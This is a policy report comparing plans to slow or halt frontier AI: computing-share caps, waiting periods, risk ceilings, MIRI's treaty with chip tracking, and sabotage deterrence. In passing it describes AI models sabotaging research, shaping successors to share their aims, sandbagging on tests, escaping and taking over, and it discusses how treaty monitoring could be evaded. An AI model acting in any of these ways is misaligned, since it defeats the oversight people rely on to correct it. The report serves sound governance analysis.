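The nine-month rule would slow progress less at first and more later, when AI does most of the research and using an old model is a greater disadvantage. This could make the rule easier to pass, because people who doubt that AI will speed up AI research would expect it to change very little and have little reason to object. The rule would also let the public use a new model before the company's own research depended on it, and would delay the moment when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

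### How much risk would a ceiling allow?

The risk ceiling most directly targets what the AI Futures Project cares about. Assessors with employee-level access would forecast each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would average their estimates. A company that reduced its risk could then develop AI faster. For instance, if it caught a model trying to corrupt its successor, it would have a strong reason to withdraw that model instead of just slowing down.

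The AI Futures Project offers an example in which AI needs a year and a half, at full speed, to get from automating all coding to beating top experts at nearly everything. At that speed the chance of a takeover is 75 percent. With the ceiling in place it falls to about 40 percent, which for three companies means roughly 1 percent per company per month. Over 18 months that is 54 chances of disaster, and if they are independent the total risk is

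1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 percent.

But the ceiling is meant to lengthen the dangerous period. If that period lasted 90 months, the same monthly ceiling would allow a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 percent. To keep total risk at 40 percent, the ceiling would have to fall below 0.6 percent a month. A monthly ceiling alone therefore controls total risk poorly, and regulators would also need an overall risk budget.

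The AI Futures Project admits that its risk ceiling is enormous compared with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI takeover to within one percentage point. Companies would therefore lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the assessors to punish a company it disliked. Computing shares are harder to abuse because every company has the same number to meet. In August, the AI Futures Project called the ceiling ideal if the government ran it well. By December, when Lifland replied to Amodei, it preferred caps on research computing for now.

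### Could Washington start now?

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation, but that preparing would make it more effective and less costly. It recommends testing all the options on a small scale, beginning with an open safety share of 5 to 20 percent. The government could also vet auditors and negotiate their access before it needs them. Companies could develop software that proves what their chips have been running. A company could probably defeat such proofs only by tampering with its own hardware. The AI Futures Project considers this unlikely, though a foreign state might try.

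This argument is more convincing about auditing than about law. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that nobody has ever used the available statutes to pace a technology. The Defense Production Act gives the government power over how industry allocates its resources, but Congress wrote it to increase factory production, and a court might not let officials use it to limit what data centres do. A new regulation usually takes 12 to 24 months of drafting and public comment, and a single district judge could then suspend it.

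The government can sometimes move faster, as the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic showed. But that order governed who could use two finished models, and a rule on how every company divides its computing power would be much easier to challenge. The AI Futures Project accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress. Passing a statute quickly is harder than hiring auditors quickly, so legal authority is probably the most useful thing to prepare.

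### Amodei's principles for a law

Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. In his September essay, he writes that he has changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons: AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it helps build the next generation, and OpenAI had a breach in July. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents, more capable but with no better motives, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

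His principles for legislation are risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Companies would have to report serious incidents publicly and assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would also test the models. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors do. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. This goes well beyond the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires officials to wait for an incident.

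Lifland supports the evaluators and the tests. He expects arguments over how the blocking power is used in individual cases, because the science of risk assessment is so poor, but he would still rather have the government decide than the companies.

The speed limit is Amodei's waiting period, a milder form of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. Significantly more capable models would have to wait 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

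In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his current proposals would not provide that much time. His broader blocking power might, but only if officials used it for months on end.

Anthropic has started on some of this voluntarily. It has embedded evaluators and a 14-day wait, which could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed a large training run by six weeks, but Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues.

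Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. This protects the public from misuse, but it does not stop Anthropic's researchers from using the models after the 14 days, so the company could end up further ahead of what everyone else can see. The nine-month rule would have the opposite effect.

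Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres per hour to 85. The comparison is harsh, but he is right that the delay would be small. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six more generations of models would add only 84 days.

### What Congress might do

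Some of these preparations are already in bills. IFP points to the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Act would also require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under the AI Kill Switch Act. IFP notes that existing laws in California and New York would not have required OpenAI to disclose its July breach.

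Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders want to act on AI, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Jurkovic suggests lobbying Washington for aggressive pacing or a pause only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face breach. Otherwise, he would focus on the companies and on California.

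What states could do would depend on what a federal law allowed. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei says that federal rules should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

### Is pacing defined well enough to legislate?

Three groups that all favour being able to pace AI mean different things by it.

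| | What it would slow | Where the line is | What happens at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Automated research likely to cause severe harm | Thresholds that CAISI has yet to write | Government encourages companies to move resources |
| AI Futures Project | The arrival of AI above a given capability | Shares of computing, age of model, or monthly risk | Companies must comply |
| Amodei | Capabilities growth that outruns safety work | "Significantly greater" capabilities; unacceptable risk | Companies wait, or government blocks the model |

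Under IFP's version, AI could improve much faster than it does today and still count as paced. The AI Futures Project's first option would stop improvement almost entirely. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A law that told an agency to pace the frontier without defining pacing would leave Congress's most important decision, how fast AI may improve, to the agency and then the courts.

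The individual rules are better developed. The 70 and 25 percent shares could go into a statute nearly as they stand, once Congress had defined a frontier company and an outside customer. A waiting period needs more work, as the sketch in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) shows. Before using any version of a covered model for anything beyond safety tests, a company would file a digital fingerprint of that version's weights with an auditor and wait a set number of days, 10 at first and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early, for example to fight a harmful model that was already loose.

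The difficult part is deciding which models the law covers. Suppose it applies to any model that scores at least 10 points higher than the one before, and a company improves its model in three steps of 4 points. No step reaches 10, so the company never has to wait. In annawang's version, each model is compared with the last one that completed a wait, so the rule applies at the third step, when the total gain reaches 12 points.

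The wait would block the use of a model but not its further training. If it also blocked training, annawang argues, companies would submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused. Allowing training is a reasonable choice for a rule meant to give testers time, but a poor one for a government that wants a halt.

Risk ceilings and IFP's thresholds are the least ready. Both depend on measurements that nobody can yet make reliably, so Congress could do little more than create a body to develop those measurements. This is a good argument for funding CAISI soon and for starting with rules about computing and waiting periods.

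### Is domestic action enough?

The AI Futures Project and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety work needs. In August the AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimated that China would take longer, about a year, to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies would have no new American models and methods to copy. Domestic pacing could therefore provide about a year. In the project's example, domestic action cuts the risk of a takeover from 75 percent to 40 percent. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement such as the group's Plan A.

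Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes him to mean that domestic measures would probably be enough, though he notes that Amodei never quite says so. The third step of Amodei's September plan is coordination with China, and he has welcomed a new hotline between the US and Chinese governments for reporting AI incidents. But he rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

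Lifland wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If China raced ahead regardless, American companies would resume development, as slowly as they could without losing.

IFP would rather lengthen the lead. In August it estimated that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and led by about eight months in model quality. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the computing advantage to well over a hundredfold, which would add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones could add about seven more months, by an American industry estimate. IFP thinks the lead might exceed two years in the best case. It supports three bills that Amodei also backs: the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines, the AI OVERWATCH Act on exports of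 advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act.

A two-year lead would cover the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, but not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. A single theft could wipe out most of that lead, because American companies cannot currently stop a capable foreign state from stealing their model weights. The AI Futures Project concludes that slowing down while improving security might leave the United States further ahead than racing would. That is plausible if the companies use the time to improve security, but none of the four options requires them to.

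The evidence so far doesn't show whether one year of safety work is enough or twenty are needed, and Amodei's confidence seems harder to justify than Lifland's caution. If Amodei is wrong, a country that has prepared only domestic measures will have used up its lead and have no agreement to fall back on. IFP asks Washington to use its AI talks with China, which began in September 2026, to start work on shared guidelines and compare ways of verifying them. The AI Futures Project expects that, without such groundwork, an international slowdown might begin with each country switching off most of its AI chips.

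## What would a worldwide halt need in place?

A halt in one country would not delay frontier AI for long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

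The paper, by four MIRI researchers, contains a full fifteen-article treaty with commentary on each article. It is also known as Plan S. The researchers see no political will for such a treaty yet, but they want a text ready in case world leaders change their minds. In a conference version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues link the treaty to a statement from late 2025. In that statement, tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

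### Why MIRI's researchers prefer a halt

The case for the treaty starts from the research agenda that Barnett and Scher published in May 2025. They compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate each on four dangers. One is lock-in, where the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
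|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies carry on much as they do now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states hold each other back by threatening each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

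A US national project does badly because winning the race would leave the United States with a system nobody knows how to steer, and rivals would have a reason to attack before the system was finished. Under light-touch regulation, companies keep racing and publish models that terrorists could use. Barnett and Scher also doubt governments would leave such a powerful military technology to private companies for long. Threats of sabotage might slow AI without much cooperation, but only while each state could see and disrupt what the others were building.

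Barnett and Scher based these ratings on their own judgement and assumed that the halt works, which favours it. If one country kept a secret project going, the others would face many of the dangers of a race without knowing they were in one. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks. The table is good evidence that a working halt would be safer than a race, but not that governments could achieve one.

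Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, such as an escaped AI system. A pause of months or years would follow, then a long moratorium. Barnett and Scher leave open whether the United States should pause first, as Lifland wants.

Much of the design for a halt had still not been worked out in May 2025. The agenda lists about 400 research questions, including whether a US president who wanted to halt AI tomorrow could do so, and what the simplest useful off switch would be. The treaty answers some of the international questions.

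### A council of two

The treaty would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would set policy and the budget, and all its decisions would need both countries' agreement. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

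In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) explained that an earlier draft of the treaty relied on a new international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The published version gives more power to the two governments. Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty can adapt faster if fewer countries have to approve each change, and that no agreement would work without these two.

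Both points are reasonable, but other countries would have to give up a lot of control. France or India, for example, would let two foreign powers decide what its companies may train. In return, members could own and make AI chips under supervision, while non-members could do neither without risking sanctions or worse. The council could also admit more countries. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, is a special case because China would object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

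### What could anyone still train?

The treaty sorts training by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The ban is very strict. It begins at a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, below the training compute of some existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low number because they don't know where the danger begins and want to leave room for better methods.

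Companies could keep running the models they already have. They could also modify them a little. For a model with 200 billion weights, the limit on further training would allow

10²³ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 83 billion tokens

of new text, less than a hundredth of the 10 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a full training run. That is enough to fix some faults or keep the model up to date, but not to rebuild it.

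Anyone planning a training run in the monitored range would have to show officials all the code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

These limits would mean little if people could train models out of the inspectors' sight. The treaty therefore requires every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The treaty rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, it is about twice as fast. If the chips achieve half of that higher speed, a cluster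 at the limit performs

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

It would reach the thresholds in these times:

| Threshold | With 8-bit numbers | With 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 14.6 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 4 years |

Scher and colleagues consider two years long enough to make a banned run from scratch impractical. The limit on further training is much easier to break, because someone could download a powerful open model and exceed the limit in about ten weeks on a cluster small enough to stay outside the monitored facilities. The August draft set the cluster size limit at eight H100s, which would double the time to about five months but would also give inspectors many more clusters to find.

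Someone evading the treaty could also link several small clusters over the internet. Ten of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if linking them caused no loss of efficiency. The treaty would count them as one large cluster, which the owner would have to declare, but inspectors would first have to discover the link.

### Finding the chips and watching them

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. Members would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would stay on the list until officials had certified its destruction.

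The paper's own timetable for the search is slower than the treaty's deadline:

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Found by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Less than 1.2 days |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | Less than 12 days |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | Less than 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 117 days to 2 years |

Many countries would therefore miss the deadline for small clusters even if they tried hard. A hidden cluster of nearly 100 chips could finish several banned runs before the end of the second year.

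The biggest sites are easy to find. An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters use similar amounts of electricity and could hide a data centre. Finding smaller clusters would require ordinary detective work, such as checking sales records, interviewing the technicians who install cooling systems, and posing as buyers on the black market. Governments could also pay people to hand in their chips.

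In the August talk, Scher was confident about finding large data centres but unsure about small ones. Smuggling makes the small ones harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If 1,000 of those chips, 1 percent of the lower figure, ended up in one hidden building, they could finish a banned training run in 12 days.

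New chips should be easier to track because, by Scher's rough estimate, three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips. Monitors would follow each chip from the factory until someone installed it in a declared facility, and would also watch the makers of high-speed memory. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could limit total production so that no country could build up a stock and then leave the treaty. It would also have to approve every sale of chipmaking machines, even between members, because a factory can produce chips for much longer than the few years that each chip is useful.

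Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. One fairly simple method is to connect groups of chips with slow cables. This would hinder training more than answering users' questions, because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates, while chips that answer questions have much less to send each other. Inspectors could also use spot checks like those IFP describes. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a site was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

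All this assumes that running existing models is safe. When Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty, they thought existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption no longer holds if Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development. A treaty signed now might require inspectors to know what each model is working on, which is much more intrusive than checking whether a site is training one.

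### Can governments ban research?

Limiting computing is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less of it. The paper uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Sudden jumps are a bigger problem because they give little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed to about a seventh. An approach unlike today's methods might need very few chips.

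The treaty therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI;
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or get round the limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Members could not fund, publish, teach or host anything on the banned list. Work on particular uses would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

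American courts might not accept a ban on AI research. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. Scher, who calls the idea of a ban "only a little crazy", concedes that the law is still unclear. Nuclear weapons research began inside a secret government programme, whereas thousands of people in private companies already know how to build advanced AI.

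Checking that other countries were complying would be harder still. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Intelligence agencies could plausibly track that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a government setting up a secret project could recruit lesser-known researchers from among them.

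Scher described verification of the research ban as "one of our big question marks". Both governments might hold back some chips and some of their best scientists, each expecting the other to do the same. Scher and colleagues argue that a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large project, and that the people involved might report it because they feared superintelligence. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Governments could also make legal work more attractive, as a centre founded in 1994 did by employing former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful projects.

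This is a decent answer for large projects, but according to the paper, a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to explore a new approach. Tracking human researchers would also reveal much less if AI systems did most of the research.

### Who would inspect a military base?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have large computers and will not want foreign inspectors near them. Barnett and Scher listed this as an unsolved problem in May 2025. The proposed treaty would give sensitive sites more automated monitoring and fewer inspector visits.

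Monitoring a site from outside has some precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain missile factories and x-ray some of those vehicles without entering the factories. Power use, heat and network traffic offer similar clues about a data centre. But Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably also require tamper-proof cameras, special features in the chips, or inspectors inside. Governments would be least willing to accept these at military sites. Other members might also resent the special treatment.

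A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a *challenge inspection*. If the Executive Council agreed, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

The council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own bases. The host country would also have to approve the inspectors. These rules would work reasonably well against a smaller member, but they give a veto to each of the two members most likely to cheat. Removing that veto for inspections on a member's own territory would be a simple improvement, though it might make both countries less willing to sign.

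Without inspections, the United States and China would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies. The Technical Body would have to give them everything it learned, and members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide forbidden work from them. Secret military projects would still need chips, and Scher and colleagues expect most of those chips to have passed through a traceable supplier. Inspectors could therefore compare a sample of sales records with the chips a country had declared.

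### What happens to a country that refuses?

The treaty would apply pressure to non-members as well as members, starting with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. If these failed, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacking member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

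Scher and colleagues openly include military force because they think a clear threat is more likely to deter. They cite the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which included sanctions, the Stuxnet computer attack and, in June 2025, Israeli and American airstrikes. This campaign is a precedent for using force but does not prove that force works. They also acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A nuclear treaty can still be useful after four such failures, but by MIRI's reasoning an AI treaty would have to work without any.

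Threats of force would also be much less credible against China or the United States, since an attack on either could start a nuclear war. The treaty would probably restrain them only while both believed that superintelligence would be a disaster for whoever built it.

Under the draft agreement, members could leave with a year's notice, but they would first have to give up or disable all their large chip clusters, and they could still be attacked afterwards if they tried to build superintelligence. A small country might comply with these terms, but a superpower that had decided to leave probably wouldn't. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options they left out, such as chips that need several countries' permission to run, or data centres on neutral territory that the host could seize.

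### First steps

An appendix to the paper lists measures that governments and others could begin now. It doesn't rank them and often doesn't specify who should act, but most would fall to the US government.

| Who | What to do first |
|---|---|
| US government | Find out where AI chips are; create a strategy group led by the White House and a team to assess AI models; fund better chip controls; plan for AI incidents |
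| US and Chinese governments | Set up hotlines; agree standards for open models that might help someone make biological weapons |
| Other countries with large AI industries | Share the locations of large data centres |
| AI companies | Tell key officials about important advances in confidence; improve security; help to develop chip controls |
| Nonprofits | Train experts where there are too few |

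The paper also recommends that governments not build secret data centres, which would make a later agreement much harder to verify. Most of these steps would be useful even if no treaty followed. A government that knew where its chips were could enforce export controls more effectively, and better security would protect companies from ordinary spies.

Another appendix describes six stages through which the world might reach a treaty and eventually end the halt.

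| Stage | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Building confidence | A joint US–Chinese declaration; a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections; early chip tracking |
| 2. Sharing information | Secure channels between senior officials; confidential yearly reports on important AI systems and data centres; advance notice of large training runs |
| 3. Preparing limits | Negotiations on the treaty's restrictions; tests of ways to check how chips are being used |
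| 4. The treaty | All the restrictions take effect |
| 5. Solving the problems | Research on making superintelligence safe; preparation for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power |
| 6. Superintelligence | Countries build it using those solutions, under continued supervision |

Each stage produces something the next one needs. For example, the chip records from the first stage would help each side check the reports it received in the second, and the tests in the third would show whether inspectors could enforce the fourth. But Scher and colleagues set no deadlines or conditions for moving from one stage to the next. They call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

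The plan has no timetable, which is a serious gap given its premise that time is short. No limit on training would apply until the fourth stage, and the two governments could spend years exchanging reports while AI kept advancing. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of on-and-off negotiations. A better plan would set dates, or name events that would make both countries skip ahead to later stages.

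China might at least agree to the early stages. A memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 collects Chinese government statements since 2017 that signal a willingness to engage on global AI governance. Letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres would be a much bigger commitment than talks.

The paper is clearer about how the halt might end. Possible conditions include a research field with a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI, and broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. Strong protection against misuse and theft would also be required. A single project under worldwide supervision could then proceed cautiously. The council would review the treaty every three years, but the treaty would have no end date.

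### ControlAI's twenty-year plan

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* has a similar aim but begins with national laws. In its first phase, Safety, countries would immediately create institutions and laws, including a licensing system for AI developers, to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, international institutions would prevent rivalry between states or a rogue developer from making those controls collapse. The third and last phase is about building powerful AI that remains under human control.

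A willing country can start with its own laws before China and the United States agree on anything. However, its companies would bear the cost first, and the laws might not gain much time if other countries carried on.

The two plans also describe the danger differently. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti discusses the dangers of self-improving AI and of "unbounded" AI, whose abilities nobody can reliably limit in advance. Rules about such abilities address the danger more directly than a limit on FLOP does. But regulators would have to recognise the abilities in time, and a model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test.

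*Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (Apart Research, 2025), an entry in a June 2025 contest to find flaws in the plan, raised the problem of sandbagging and argued that countries would have too little reason to join the treaty system. It concluded that even its own recommendations could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. MIRI's treaty gives countries a stronger reason to join, since non-members would lose access to new AI chips, and it does not promise a particular length of time. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard the safety problems are.

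### What would it cost?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt the world would go without some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and AI companies and financial markets would lose money. They also acknowledge that inspections might expose commercial and military secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers to track researchers and control computing.

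The money at stake is enough by itself to make a worldwide halt harder than earlier bans. Scher compares a halt with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion in August 2025. The first figure is annual sales and the second is a company's value, but the gap is so large that the comparison is still useful.

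Scher and colleagues reply to people who fear authoritarian government that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong argument against racing, but a weaker one against slower domestic development with outside evaluators, which would avoid some of that concentration of power without giving governments control over so much research.

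Scher and colleagues disagree with people who would prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that chips and secret data centres will keep spreading in the meantime. Others hope that a short pause would be enough because AI will solve the safety problems for us, but Scher and colleagues argue that an AI strong enough to do so may already be dangerous.

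Some critics worry that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues leaves too many chips in use. If a country expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours and train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. If governments had dismantled the chips and factories instead, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues considered this but decided that existing AI services were too valuable to give up, so their treaty depends on other countries being ready to act within days.

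## Should rival states be able to disable each other's AI computing?

Two other plans go further than MIRI's treaty by making each side's power to interrupt its rivals the main restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy*, from March 2025, is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down together, and each gets the means to disable the other's new data centres.

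### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would have good reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. The rival could dominate every other country if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. A government that expects this response has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence. They call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

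A threatened state could respond in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building, and where.
2. Hackers or blackmailed insiders secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting its data so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The state threatens targets unrelated to AI, and the dispute becomes a wider conflict.

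Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, but a state would still need hackers who can disable a rival's AI project. It would also have to tell its rivals in advance what would provoke an attack and how its responses would escalate in severity. They recommend that both sides build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and let each other see into them, perhaps through AI inspectors that reveal no secrets. The two sides should also work out which projects are dangerous and which are ordinary commercial AI.

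Deterrence appeals mainly because it can work without a treaty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats MAIM as an alternative to a race, because each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself up. But MAIM is an incomplete off switch, since a government prepared to sabotage a foreign laboratory would still have no means of stopping its own companies. Threats of sabotage would not deter terrorists either, so Hendrycks and colleagues add chip controls to keep dangerous AI away from them.

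### Would the threat work?

The threat of sabotage deters only if each state can tell when its rival is getting close to superintelligence. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A satellite can show how big a data centre is, but not whether the chips inside are serving a chatbot or training a system that designs its own successors. Even the owner may not know what its models are doing, as OpenAI's July breach showed.

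Spies could detect some of what satellites miss. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, assumes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies. If he is right, China would probably know about an American project in advance. It is less clear that the United States could learn as much about a Chinese project, and deterrence requires each country to be able to detect what the other is doing.

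A state might also attack by mistake. It could take an ordinary training run for a bid for superintelligence, or blame a rival for an accidental failure at one of its own data centres. Clear warnings and remote sites would reduce the danger, but *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a serious problem because nearly every other plan calls for companies to improve their security against model theft, which would also make sabotage harder.

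Companies could also spread a project over many sites. Destroying one building achieves little if twenty others hold copies of the weights and can carry on training. But frontier development needs enormous numbers of chips, and Kokotajlo's team estimates that large data centres hold about 99 percent of the computing useful for AI progress. An insider who corrupts the training data also damages the model wherever it runs. Still, an attacker who had to hit twenty sites would need much more force, and the rival would be more likely to treat the attack as war.

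In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz calls the proposal very interesting and far from crazy, provided its assumptions hold. The assumption that rivals can observe each other's AI projects looks weakest. It would be much safer if rivals could inspect each other's data centres by agreement and disable them without bombs, as Kokotajlo's team proposes.

### A slower race under inspection

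A 90-page edition of Plan A appeared on July 9, 2026, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). Its story of the years 2027 to 2040 shows how its authors think governments should act, not how they expect them to. The subtitle calls it the least bad plan its authors know of.

Kokotajlo gives the plan four principles. Governments would ban sudden bursts of progress in which AI improves AI. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, but keep customer conversations and model weights private. Other companies and countries would be free to catch up. Both sides would be able to undo much of the growth in computing if the agreement collapsed.

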